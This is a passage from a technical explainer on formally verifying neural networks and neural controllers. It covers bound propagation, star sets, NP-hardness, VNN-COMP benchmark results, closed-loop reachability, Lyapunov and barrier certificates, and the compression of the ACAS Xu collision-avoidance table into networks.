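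A ReLU bends the set, and a zonotope cannot bend. The usual remedy is to enclose the ReLU in a band. Between −2 and 2, its output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so we can write h = z/2 + ½ + ½e, where e is a new number between −1 and 1. For the two neurons together this gives

y = x₁ + 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as that of the linear relaxation. The lower bound is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic, because the band extends below zero.

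A star set also consists of a centre and directions, but any linear inequalities may restrict the multipliers. A tool can therefore cut a star in two where a neuron's sum changes sign, keep one part as it is, and set the neuron's output to zero in the other. In the example, this yields four stars, one for each on-off pattern. Together they fill the triangle of pairs (h₁, h₂) with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This is the hidden layer's exact output set, and the largest value of h₁ + h₂ on it is 2. To save time, a tool can instead keep a single star that encloses the relaxed neurons, but this raises the bound back to 3.

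*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how tools use these sets. CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes and split the problem into cases. NNV and nnenum use star sets. NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries coarse star sets, then finer ones, and computes the exact set only as a last resort. If the property fails, the exact computation can return every input that violates it, which is more useful for repairing a network than a single counterexample.

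### Why the problem is hard in general

Complete methods all split into cases, and the NP-completeness of the problem is a reason to think that no method can always avoid this. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast algorithm for this problem, which nobody has found, would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem with quickly checkable solutions.

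The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true, and compute "not r" as 1 − r. The clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

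This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The total is the sum of these values over all m clauses. The formula is satisfiable if some input of only zeros and ones makes the total equal to m.

Values between 0 and 1 would break this encoding. If every variable is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs a second output, the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, which we require to be 0. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so this requirement forces every variable to be 0 or 1. An input that meets both requirements exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast, complete verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

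Katz and colleagues published a reduction of this type, but the expression they used to exclude values between 0 and 1 allows all of them. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof. They also corrected the argument that solutions are quick to check, which failed because an input might need an enormous number of digits. They supply the on-off pattern instead of the input. Once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time.

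The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But Sälzer and Lange also show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and linear neurons there are, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

### Why many instances are still quick

Stable neurons cause no case splits, and on a small input set most neurons tend to be stable. In the example, if x₁ ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, both sums lie between 0.1 and 1.4. Both neurons are then always on, so y is exactly 2x₁ and the problem is linear.

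Katz and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, although they did not report what share of neurons was stable. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, they often found that tighter bounds fixed all the others. They also tested whether an aircraft network keeps giving the same advice when each input changes by up to δ. For the same network and test point, the proof took longer as the input set grew, from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds for δ = 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1.

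More direct evidence comes from Relusplitter, a program that makes verification problems harder without changing the function the network computes. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones. This is possible because, for any number t,

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

so two neurons that switch at t can replace one that merely passes z along. The new network gives the same output for every input, but a verifier has more cases to consider. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it represents its function as well as on the function itself.

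### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on current tools comes from the yearly competition VNN-COMP. In 2026 it had 13 entrants and 3,373 instances in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. All tools ran on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Developers could choose between a machine with 64 processor cores and machines with a GPU, and ten of the 13 entrants chose a GPU.

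A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time or answers "unknown", and loses 150 points for each wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks gets 100. They usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A false proof may go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample, and verifiers do sometimes give wrong answers.

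Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new verifier written with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 instances settled, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. The organisers conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

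One entrant, SuperSimple, uses no case splits. It searches for a counterexample by moving the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it runs CROWN and α-CROWN, then stops. It settled 1,551 instances, nearly half of the total, but 1,007 of those were counterexamples. It proved only 544, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, so most of the proofs depended on branching or other refinements.

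### ACAS Xu as a yardstick

Progress is easiest to see on the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues used, because researchers have tested every generation of tools on them. The benchmark consists of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the lowest score determines the advice. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

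In 2017, solution times ranged from seconds to days. One property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain limit. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 110 hours in total, with 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove another property, that a certain network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in altitude.

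The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT proved the property about distant, slower aircraft in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks. The property about strong turns is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. On one of the hard instances, these three tools took between 13 and 18 seconds, and eight of the other ten tools did not finish.

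Better hardware accounts for some of the speed-up, but GPUs are not essential, since nnenum also found all 139 proofs using only processor cores. Developers have had nine years to tune their tools on these 186 problems, so the tools may perform better on them than on a new controller of the same size.

### What the size of a benchmark means

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances, but this does not show that verifiers can handle every network of that size. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can alter its classification. Some instances vary a single pixel, and others vary all 150,528 input values. A proof applies only to slightly altered versions of that photograph. The ACAS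 Xu properties cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so a proof about a much smaller network can establish more about how a controller behaves.

Nor does the number of parameters predict which problems are hard, as these results for α,β-CROWN show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
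| CIFAR100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The transformers are among the smallest image networks, but they contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

The percentages also depend on how the benchmark proposers chose the instances. For the ViT, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, they removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so a random sample would give higher success rates. But the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, including these three, and may have favoured problems that suit its methods.

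Kaulen ran a less selective test of α,β-CROWN, using 10,000 test images for each of six image networks that had been trained to be both robust and easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time, and for one network 14% did. These timeouts matter to an engineer who needs a proof for every case, even when a tool's average looks good.

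## How is the whole loop of network and vehicle proved safe?

A loop with one state variable is enough to show why exact bounds on a network's output do not settle what the vehicle will do. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and let

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5x,

where x⁺ is the distance one control period later. Every step halves the distance, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps.

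An open-loop verifier can prove that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, and this is the tightest correct range. But the controller u = +0.5x has the same range, and it steers the car off the road. The range limits the size of the commands but does not specify which command goes with which position.

A tool that puts this range into the equation of motion must allow every combination of x and u, including x = 1 with u = 0.5. Its set of possible positions therefore grows by half at each step, from ±1 to ±1.5 metres after the first. After ten steps it reaches ±1.5¹⁰, or about ±58 metres, a bound that is sound but too loose to be useful.

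Splitting the starting range helps less than it does for a network by itself. The centre of each piece moves towards zero, as it should, but its width still grows 58-fold in ten steps. It takes 58 pieces to keep all the final sets within 1 metre of the centre. If a plant with 12 state variables behaved like this in each of them, the tool would need 58¹² pieces, or about 10²¹.

### Keeping the dependence

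The remedy is to write every quantity as a formula in the starting state. If the starting position is e, any number between −1 and 1, the command is −0.5e and the next position is e − 0.5e = 0.5e. The set shrinks by half because the tool subtracts multiples of the same e instead of treating the position and the command as unrelated ranges.

The zonotopes and star sets of the previous section do this with linear formulas, in which each state variable and each command is a weighted sum of the same numbers. Where the plant is nonlinear, the tool adds a new number to cover the error of the linear approximation, as it does for a ReLU.

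A vehicle's equations of motion are rarely linear. A car with speed v and heading θ moves east at v cos θ, so a range of headings bends a rectangular set of positions into a crescent. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose formulas may contain powers and products of the shared numbers. As e runs from −1 to 1, the pair (e, e²) describes an arc of a parabola exactly. An ordinary zonotope can only enclose the arc, for instance in a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high.

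Two other tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error. For example, for angles up to 0.5 radians, sin θ can be replaced by the polynomial θ − θ³/6 plus an interval of ±0.0003. The tools add, multiply and integrate these models, and widen the interval whenever they drop a term. The interval doesn't record how the error depends on the starting state, so it can grow from step to step like the naive bounds above. Once the interval dominates the polynomial, the computed set can grow quickly even if the true set shrinks.

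When a tool replaces the set it has computed with a box at every step, the set can grow too large, which researchers call the wrapping effect. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth on a simulated rover with one obstacle in its path. They computed the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle, once with a method that works on a grid of states and once with the tool NNV, using a box at every step. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

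### One step of a reachability tool

A reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the loop can get to, one control period after another. The lane example shows how CROWN-Reach does this if we write its controller as a network with two neurons:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

This equals −0.5x, but the tool has to find that out. It first bounds the network with CROWN, which replaces each ReLU by the lines from the previous section. For x between −1 and 1 and lower lines of slope ½, the result is

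−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

The bounds are linear functions of the state instead of plain numbers, so they preserve the dependence on it. The tool then substitutes them into the equation of motion and gets x⁺ = 0.5x ± 0.25, which lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

For a real vehicle, this second stage takes more work because the vehicle keeps moving while the command stays fixed. CROWN-Reach passes the linear bounds to Flow*, a program that integrates differential equations with Taylor models. The resulting set of possible states covers every moment of the control period, so the check cannot miss a collision between two readings. If the set contains no unsafe states, the tool goes on to the next period.

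In the example, the error of the bounds shrinks along with the set, so the radius falls by a quarter at each step. After ten steps the computed radius is 5.6 centimetres, compared with 58 metres using plain ranges and a true radius of 1 millimetre. If the 5.6-centimetre bound is too loose, the tool splits the starting set. Cutting it at x = 0 leaves one neuron on and the other off in each half, so the bounds become exact and each half shrinks as fast as the true set. CROWN-Reach follows many pieces in parallel and also runs random simulations to look for a violation.

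### What the 2026 comparison found

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmark problems, all on the same server. The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and the time horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, has reported results for only six instances, so this selection omits it.

| Problem | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
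|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | proved in 9 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 66 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |
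| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set in 227 s | undecided | no result |

No tool is best on every problem. The quadrotor must climb to about 1 metre and stay there, starting from any state in which each position and velocity is within 0.4 of zero. CROWN-Reach divided this starting set into 1,024 pieces and still took a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank the starting ranges a hundredfold. CORA, however, failed on the double pendulum.

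Docking has simple dynamics but is hard to verify. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, the only nonlinear one among the benchmarks. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance to the target. The difficulty may also arise because the starting set almost touches the unsafe set. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s, so a very small overestimate of the reachable states is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach did prove the property when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

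The cart-pole controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in 10 seconds, while the cruise controller issues 50 in 5 seconds. Each step adds some error to the computed set, and CORA succeeded only after its developers cut every starting range to 40% of its width. With four state variables, that leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original starting set.

The list of solved instances hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The developers choose settings for each problem, such as how finely to split and where to cut off the polynomials. An engineer with a new controller would first have to find suitable settings.

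### Proofs for all time

A reachability proof holds only up to its time horizon. To cover all future time, engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state whose values prove stability or safety.

A Lyapunov function proves stability. It acts as a kind of height above the target state, and the loop must always move downhill. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a function V and a target x* as

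V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for all other x, and V(x⁺) < V(x) for all x other than x*.

For the lane example, V = x² works. It is zero at the centre and positive elsewhere, and V(x⁺) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x², which is less than x² unless x is 0. This holds at every step, so the proof doesn't need to track a set of states from one step to the next.

For a neural controller, a verifier has to check the last condition over a whole region. α,β-CROWN can treat V(x⁺) − V(x) as one large network that contains the controller, the plant and V. It can then apply the bounds and splits from the previous section, processing tens of thousands of boxes of states at once on a GPU.

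The target itself causes trouble, because the decrease there is zero. Suppose the verifier bounds V(x) and V(x⁺) separately for x between a and b. The largest V(x⁺) is 0.25b² and the smallest V(x) is a², so the verifier can confirm the decrease only if b is less than 2a. The intervals must get shorter and shorter towards zero, and no finite number of them reaches it. The example code of Li and colleagues avoids this by checking a slightly different condition:

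V(x⁺) < 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001.

A single interval from −0.0019 to 0.0019 now passes, but the proof shows only that V falls to about 0.00001. This means the car ends up within about 3 millimetres of the centre, not necessarily exactly on it.

The state must also stay in the region where the verifier checked the conditions. This region is usually the set of states where V is below some constant. Since V only decreases, a state that starts in this set stays in it.

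A barrier function proves safety without any target state. Call it S. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require that S is at least 0 on all starting states and negative on all unsafe ones. The loop must also never take S from a value of 0 or more to a negative one. For continuous motion they write this last condition as

(rate of change of S) + α(S) ≥ 0 wherever S ≥ 0,

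where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(S) = S, for example, S may fall by at most S per second. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses.

In the lane example, suppose the car starts within half a metre of the centre and every position more than 1 metre away is unsafe. Then S = 1 − x² is a barrier function, because S(x⁺) = 1 − 0.25x² is at least 0.75 whenever S(x) is at least 0. In the car-following proof of the first section, the gap minus the braking distance serves as the barrier function.

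### Learning a certificate

A certificate like x² is hard to guess for a complicated machine, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A learner adjusts this network, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold on a sample of states. A verifier then checks the conditions on every state. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again.

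Suppose the lane controller overreacts, with u = −1.8x, so that x⁺ = −0.8x and the car swings from side to side. Let the certificate be a two-neuron network,

V(x) = ReLU(x) + q ReLU(−x),

and let the learner start with q = 2. The verifier finds that V rises from 1 at x = 1 to 1.6 at the next position, −0.8. With this counterexample in its sample, the learner lowers q to, say, 1.2. Now V falls from 1 to 0.96 on the way from right to left, and from 1.2 to 0.8 on the way from −1 back to 0.8. Both sides scale in proportion to x, so the decrease holds everywhere and the verifier accepts.

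The loop can also reach its time limit without finding a certificate. It is then unclear whether the controller is unsafe, the certificate network is too small, or the learner needs more time.

Two benchmarks from the 2026 competition for network verifiers indicate the size of problem that researchers now set. In LSNC-ReLU, described by Ladner and colleagues, a single network with six inputs and 275 parameters combines the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the plant, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each of the 80 instances covers a random ring of states on which V lies between two constants. The other benchmark, cersyve, contains safety certificates for plants with two to six state variables, in networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A verifier must prove the certificates' conditions over the entire bounded state space. These plants have at most half as many state variables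 as the quadrotor that CORA verified for 5 seconds.

Verification time can rise steeply with the size of the certificate. Henzinger and colleagues tested barrier functions for a satellite approaching another in orbit, a system with six state variables. The verifier SEEV took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not produced a result after two hours. It rejected a larger certificate in 6 seconds because one counterexample was enough to reject it.

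### From a proof about physics to a question about the network

For some machines, control engineers have already worked out which commands are safe, so there is no need to learn a certificate. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses these results.

It starts from a control envelope, which lists all the commands that are allowed in each state without choosing one of them. For car following, let d be the gap, c the closing speed, B the hardest braking and T the control period. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration a if, one period later, the gap still exceeds the braking distance:

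d − cT − ½aT² > (c + aT)²/(2B).

A further condition covers manoeuvres in which the gap is smallest in the middle of a period. Engineers use the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove once that every controller within the envelope avoids collisions forever. They write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted commands. The network is safe for all time if its output satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant, which here is the set of states where the gap is at least the braking distance. The one-neuron network from the first section violates the formula at a gap of 101 metres, where it fails to brake, because the left side of the inequality is 97 metres and the right side is 100.

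Ordinary verifiers cannot check such a formula, because it contains squares and they accept only linear conditions. It also joins many conditions with "and" and "or". Mosaic, the second part of the method, translates the formula, starting by enclosing each curve between straight lines. For example, for closing speeds c up to 40 m/s, the braking distance c²/16 can be bounded from above by two straight pieces, 1.25c and 3.75c − 50, which meet at 20 m/s and exceed the curve by at most 6.25 metres. Requiring a gap above these lines is stricter than necessary, so a proof of this requirement also proves the original one.

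Mosaic then divides the input space into non-overlapping regions, and in each region the formula becomes a standard query for an existing verifier. Without this division, the verifier would re-examine the same inputs for every combination of output conditions. For the car, 20 queries are enough.

Some counterexamples will be false alarms. For example, a next state with a closing speed of 30 m/s and a gap of 60 metres fails the straight-line test, which requires 62.5 metres, but the true braking distance is only 56.25 metres. Mosaic therefore uses a solver for nonlinear arithmetic to check the exact condition on all input values that share the counterexample's on-off pattern. Because the network is linear on these values, the solver needs only as many variables as the network has inputs, however many neurons it has. This step makes the method complete as well as sound.

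Teuber and colleagues checked cruise-control networks with 128 and 256 hidden neurons in 47 to 300 seconds each. They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for 0.1 seconds, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR could not prove even that. Their own tool covered all the states for unlimited time in 124 seconds. The comparison is not quite even, because their tool starts from a finished proof about the plant, while the others analyse plant and network together.

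The method needs a known envelope, which exists for following a car but not for driving through a crowded junction. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified has 270 ReLU neurons. They say the current bottleneck is a lack of suitable controllers, since few published networks stay safe indefinitely.

### What if the model of the plant is wrong?

All these proofs assume equations of motion, which never describe a real vehicle exactly because tyres wear, loads shift and roads slope. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark is a further step from the real machine, because its quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines and were replaced with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the approximation rather than to the original equations.

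A proof for one set of equations also gives no hint of how much error it tolerates. Suppose each steering command in the lane example has k times its intended effect. Then

x⁺ = x + ku = (1 − 0.5k)x.

The car still approaches the centre for any k between 0 and 4 and swings out of control for any k above 4, which checking only k = 1 would not show.

The usual reply is to prove the property for a whole range of plants. The verifier can treat k as an extra input that varies from, say, 0.5 to 2, though it then has one more dimension to split. It can model gusts and bumps as a disturbance w that takes any value within given limits. With x⁺ = 0.5x + w and w between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, the car no longer settles at the centre, but its distance from the centre is provably at most 0.2 metres plus a remainder that halves at every step.

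Wider limits make the proof apply to more situations, but they also make the controller more cautious. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. If the car ahead never changes speed, any gap is safe. If it may brake as hard as the follower, the follower needs a gap of 3 metres. If it may stop instantly, as in a crash, the follower needs 59 metres. The choice among these assumptions has to be justified outside the proof. Benchmarks tend to use mild ones. Only one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a model of a small car, has an explicit disturbance, and that disturbance changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001.

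The network may also receive a wrong state, because sensors are imperfect. Lin and colleagues let an adversary choose the error at every moment, within fixed limits. In one example, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights. They computed which commands the network could issue for each possible error, and then computed how close the rover could come to an obstacle in the worst case, using a grid of states.

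α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes on a GPU to bound the network over a grid with 100 points along each of four axes. A fifth axis would multiply the number of points by 100, which at the same speed means about 50 hours. The method is therefore impractical for a plant like the 12-variable quadrotor. It is also conservative, because loose bounds on the network enlarge the set of states counted as dangerous. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues simulated a hand-designed controller with 10,000 random trials from each grid state, the trials missed many states from which the worst-case errors lead to a collision.

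The limits on the error need evidence too. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Lin and colleagues set them from the errors observed on simulated runway images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if its errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those observed. The proof does not apply to the remaining errors or to any larger ones that a real runway may cause.

Another approach is to check the certificate while the machine is running. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues reads the satellite's current state, computes where it could be within the next few seconds for any command its thrusters allow, and verifies the barrier conditions only in that region. The monitor needs no access to the controller, and it requests a backup controller if the check fails. Each step took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond control period.

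For the certificate that SEEV could not settle in two hours, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 164 with a 20-second one. The longer look-ahead covers more states, including many the satellite would never visit. A violation does not mean the satellite would have crashed.

The monitor still predicts the motion from a model of the plant, but it starts each prediction from the measured state at every step, so model errors can build up only over the look-ahead, not over the whole flight. However, it gives no guarantee before launch, and its proof requires every check to finish on time, while the experimental results include only average times. If the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe set, the warning may come too late for the backup controller to act.

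## What happened when an aircraft collision-avoidance table was compressed into networks?

The ACAS Xu networks, a benchmark for verifiers since Reluplex, began as an attempt to save memory. Large airliners must carry TCAS, which watches nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to manoeuvre if one comes too close. Its successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the horizontal part of ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Verification papers count any such encounter as a collision.

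### Computing the table

The designers of ACAS Xu did not write rules for when to turn. They described the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Here the rewards are negative: a collision costs a great deal, and every alert costs a little, because needless alerts are a nuisance. A computer then finds the best action in every state by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule that it applies again and again:

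Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the score of action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and the factor γ discounts later rewards.

A toy version shows how this produces advice. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of turning, and γ is 1. An aircraft on a collision course stays on it for another second with probability 0.9 if it flies straight and 0.5 if it turns. Once off that course, it is safe. With one second left, flying straight scores 0.9 × (−1,000) = −900 and turning scores −1 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −501. The state is worth the better score, −501. With two seconds left, −501 replaces −1,000 in the calculation, giving −450.9 for flying straight and −251.5 for turning.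 Turning scores better whenever 11 or fewer seconds remain. With 12 seconds left, flying straight scores −2.239 and turning −2.244, so the best advice is "clear of conflict". The 11-second limit follows from the penalties and probabilities.

The real table has seven variables: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its grid has 120 million points with five scores at each, which makes 600 million numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The original table was 180 times as large, before the designers thinned out the grid where the scores change slowly.

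The system needs the advisories' scores, so it can't save space by storing only the best advisory for each state. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. It also combines the scores for different intruders.

### Why 2 gigabytes was too much

Any modern computer can hold such a table, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the table had to fit on older equipment that was already certified. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would fit. Storing each score in 16 bits, which had worked well for the airliner version, would only halve the size. Ordinary file compression would not help either, because the system needs the whole table uncompressed in memory to track several intruders.

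*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways to shrink the table. The first, called origami, splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisory, and stores similar tables only once, including those that become similar when left and right are swapped. Allowing larger differences between the tables it merges reduces the number it has to store. The second trains a single network with six hidden layers and 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores.

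| Representation | Size | Grid points where the best advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,400 MB | none |
| Origami, 15 distinct tables | 813 MB | 0.3% |
| Origami, 7 distinct tables | 447 MB | 6.0% |
| Origami, 1 table | 173 MB | 11.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.1% |

Even the smallest origami table is too large, while the network is 1,000 times smaller than the original table. Julian and colleagues tried decision trees in 2018, but trees limited to 100 megabytes changed the best advisory at more than 6% of grid points.

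### Protecting the ranking

A network can approximate the scores closely and still give the wrong advice. In the toy example with 12 seconds left, the two scores differ by only 0.005, so an error of 0.01 in one of them can reverse the ranking. Ordinary training minimises the squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. But overestimating the best action's score, or underestimating another action's score, doesn't change the advice.

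The training therefore uses an asymmetric loss, which penalises the dangerous direction more. Let e be the predicted score minus the true one. In the version of Julian and Kochenderfer, the penalty is

- e² if the error cannot change which action is best,
- c(e² + |e|) if the network scores one of the other actions too high,
- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if it scores the best action too low.

N is the number of actions, and the factor N − 1 compensates for each state having only one best action but N − 1 others. With five actions and c = 40, as they chose, an error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.0001 in the first case, 0.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Where the table advises a turn, a network trained with an earlier version that lacked the |e| term gave the same advice 90 to 94% of the time, compared with 72 to 74% for ordinary training.

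Julian and colleagues then tested the network in place of the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a collision fell from 1.55 in 10,000 with the table to 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, which also gave fewer alerts. They suggest that the network did better because its output varies smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest grid point. They add that the encounters were mostly near misses, so the drop in alerts might not carry over to ordinary traffic.

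### From one network to 45

The single network took about 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. This is a problem because there may be 30 intruders, which requires the system to evaluate hundreds of states per second on an old computer. Removing the least important connections did not solve it, because the errors had doubled by the time 60% of connections were removed. Instead, Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one network runs for each state, and the array is slightly faster than the table.

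At first, the array's collision probability was 25% higher than the table's in a new set of 10 million encounters. The team found two causes. First, the table's penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass too close created a sudden jump in the scores, and a continuous network reproduces jumps badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. Second, the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best action's score and the rest. Designers adjust the scores during operation, for example to keep a strong alert from ending early, and with the wider gap these adjustments no longer changed the advice. Training the networks on the adjusted ranking fixed this. The final array had a collision probability of 1.45 in 10,000, practically the same as the table's 1.47, though it reversed the direction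 of a turn slightly more often.

### What the 2017 proofs covered

The 45 networks that researchers verify have 50 neurons in each of their six layers, slightly more than the 45 per layer that Julian and colleagues describe. Each network produces five scores, and the lowest is the best. Together, the networks still take up only 2.4 megabytes.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten open-loop properties. It proved that none of the 42 networks they tried ever advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the own aircraft. It took 5.4 hours to prove that one network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. A third property required the network to advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex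 found an input for which the network does neither, contrary to the table.

The team tested 171 pairs of networks and properties and obtained 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. All but one of the counterexamples concern the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating the previous advisory, which the property failed to take into account.

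None of the ten properties mentions a collision, and Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. For example, a network that always advised turning towards the intruder would satisfy the first property.

### Searching backwards from a collision

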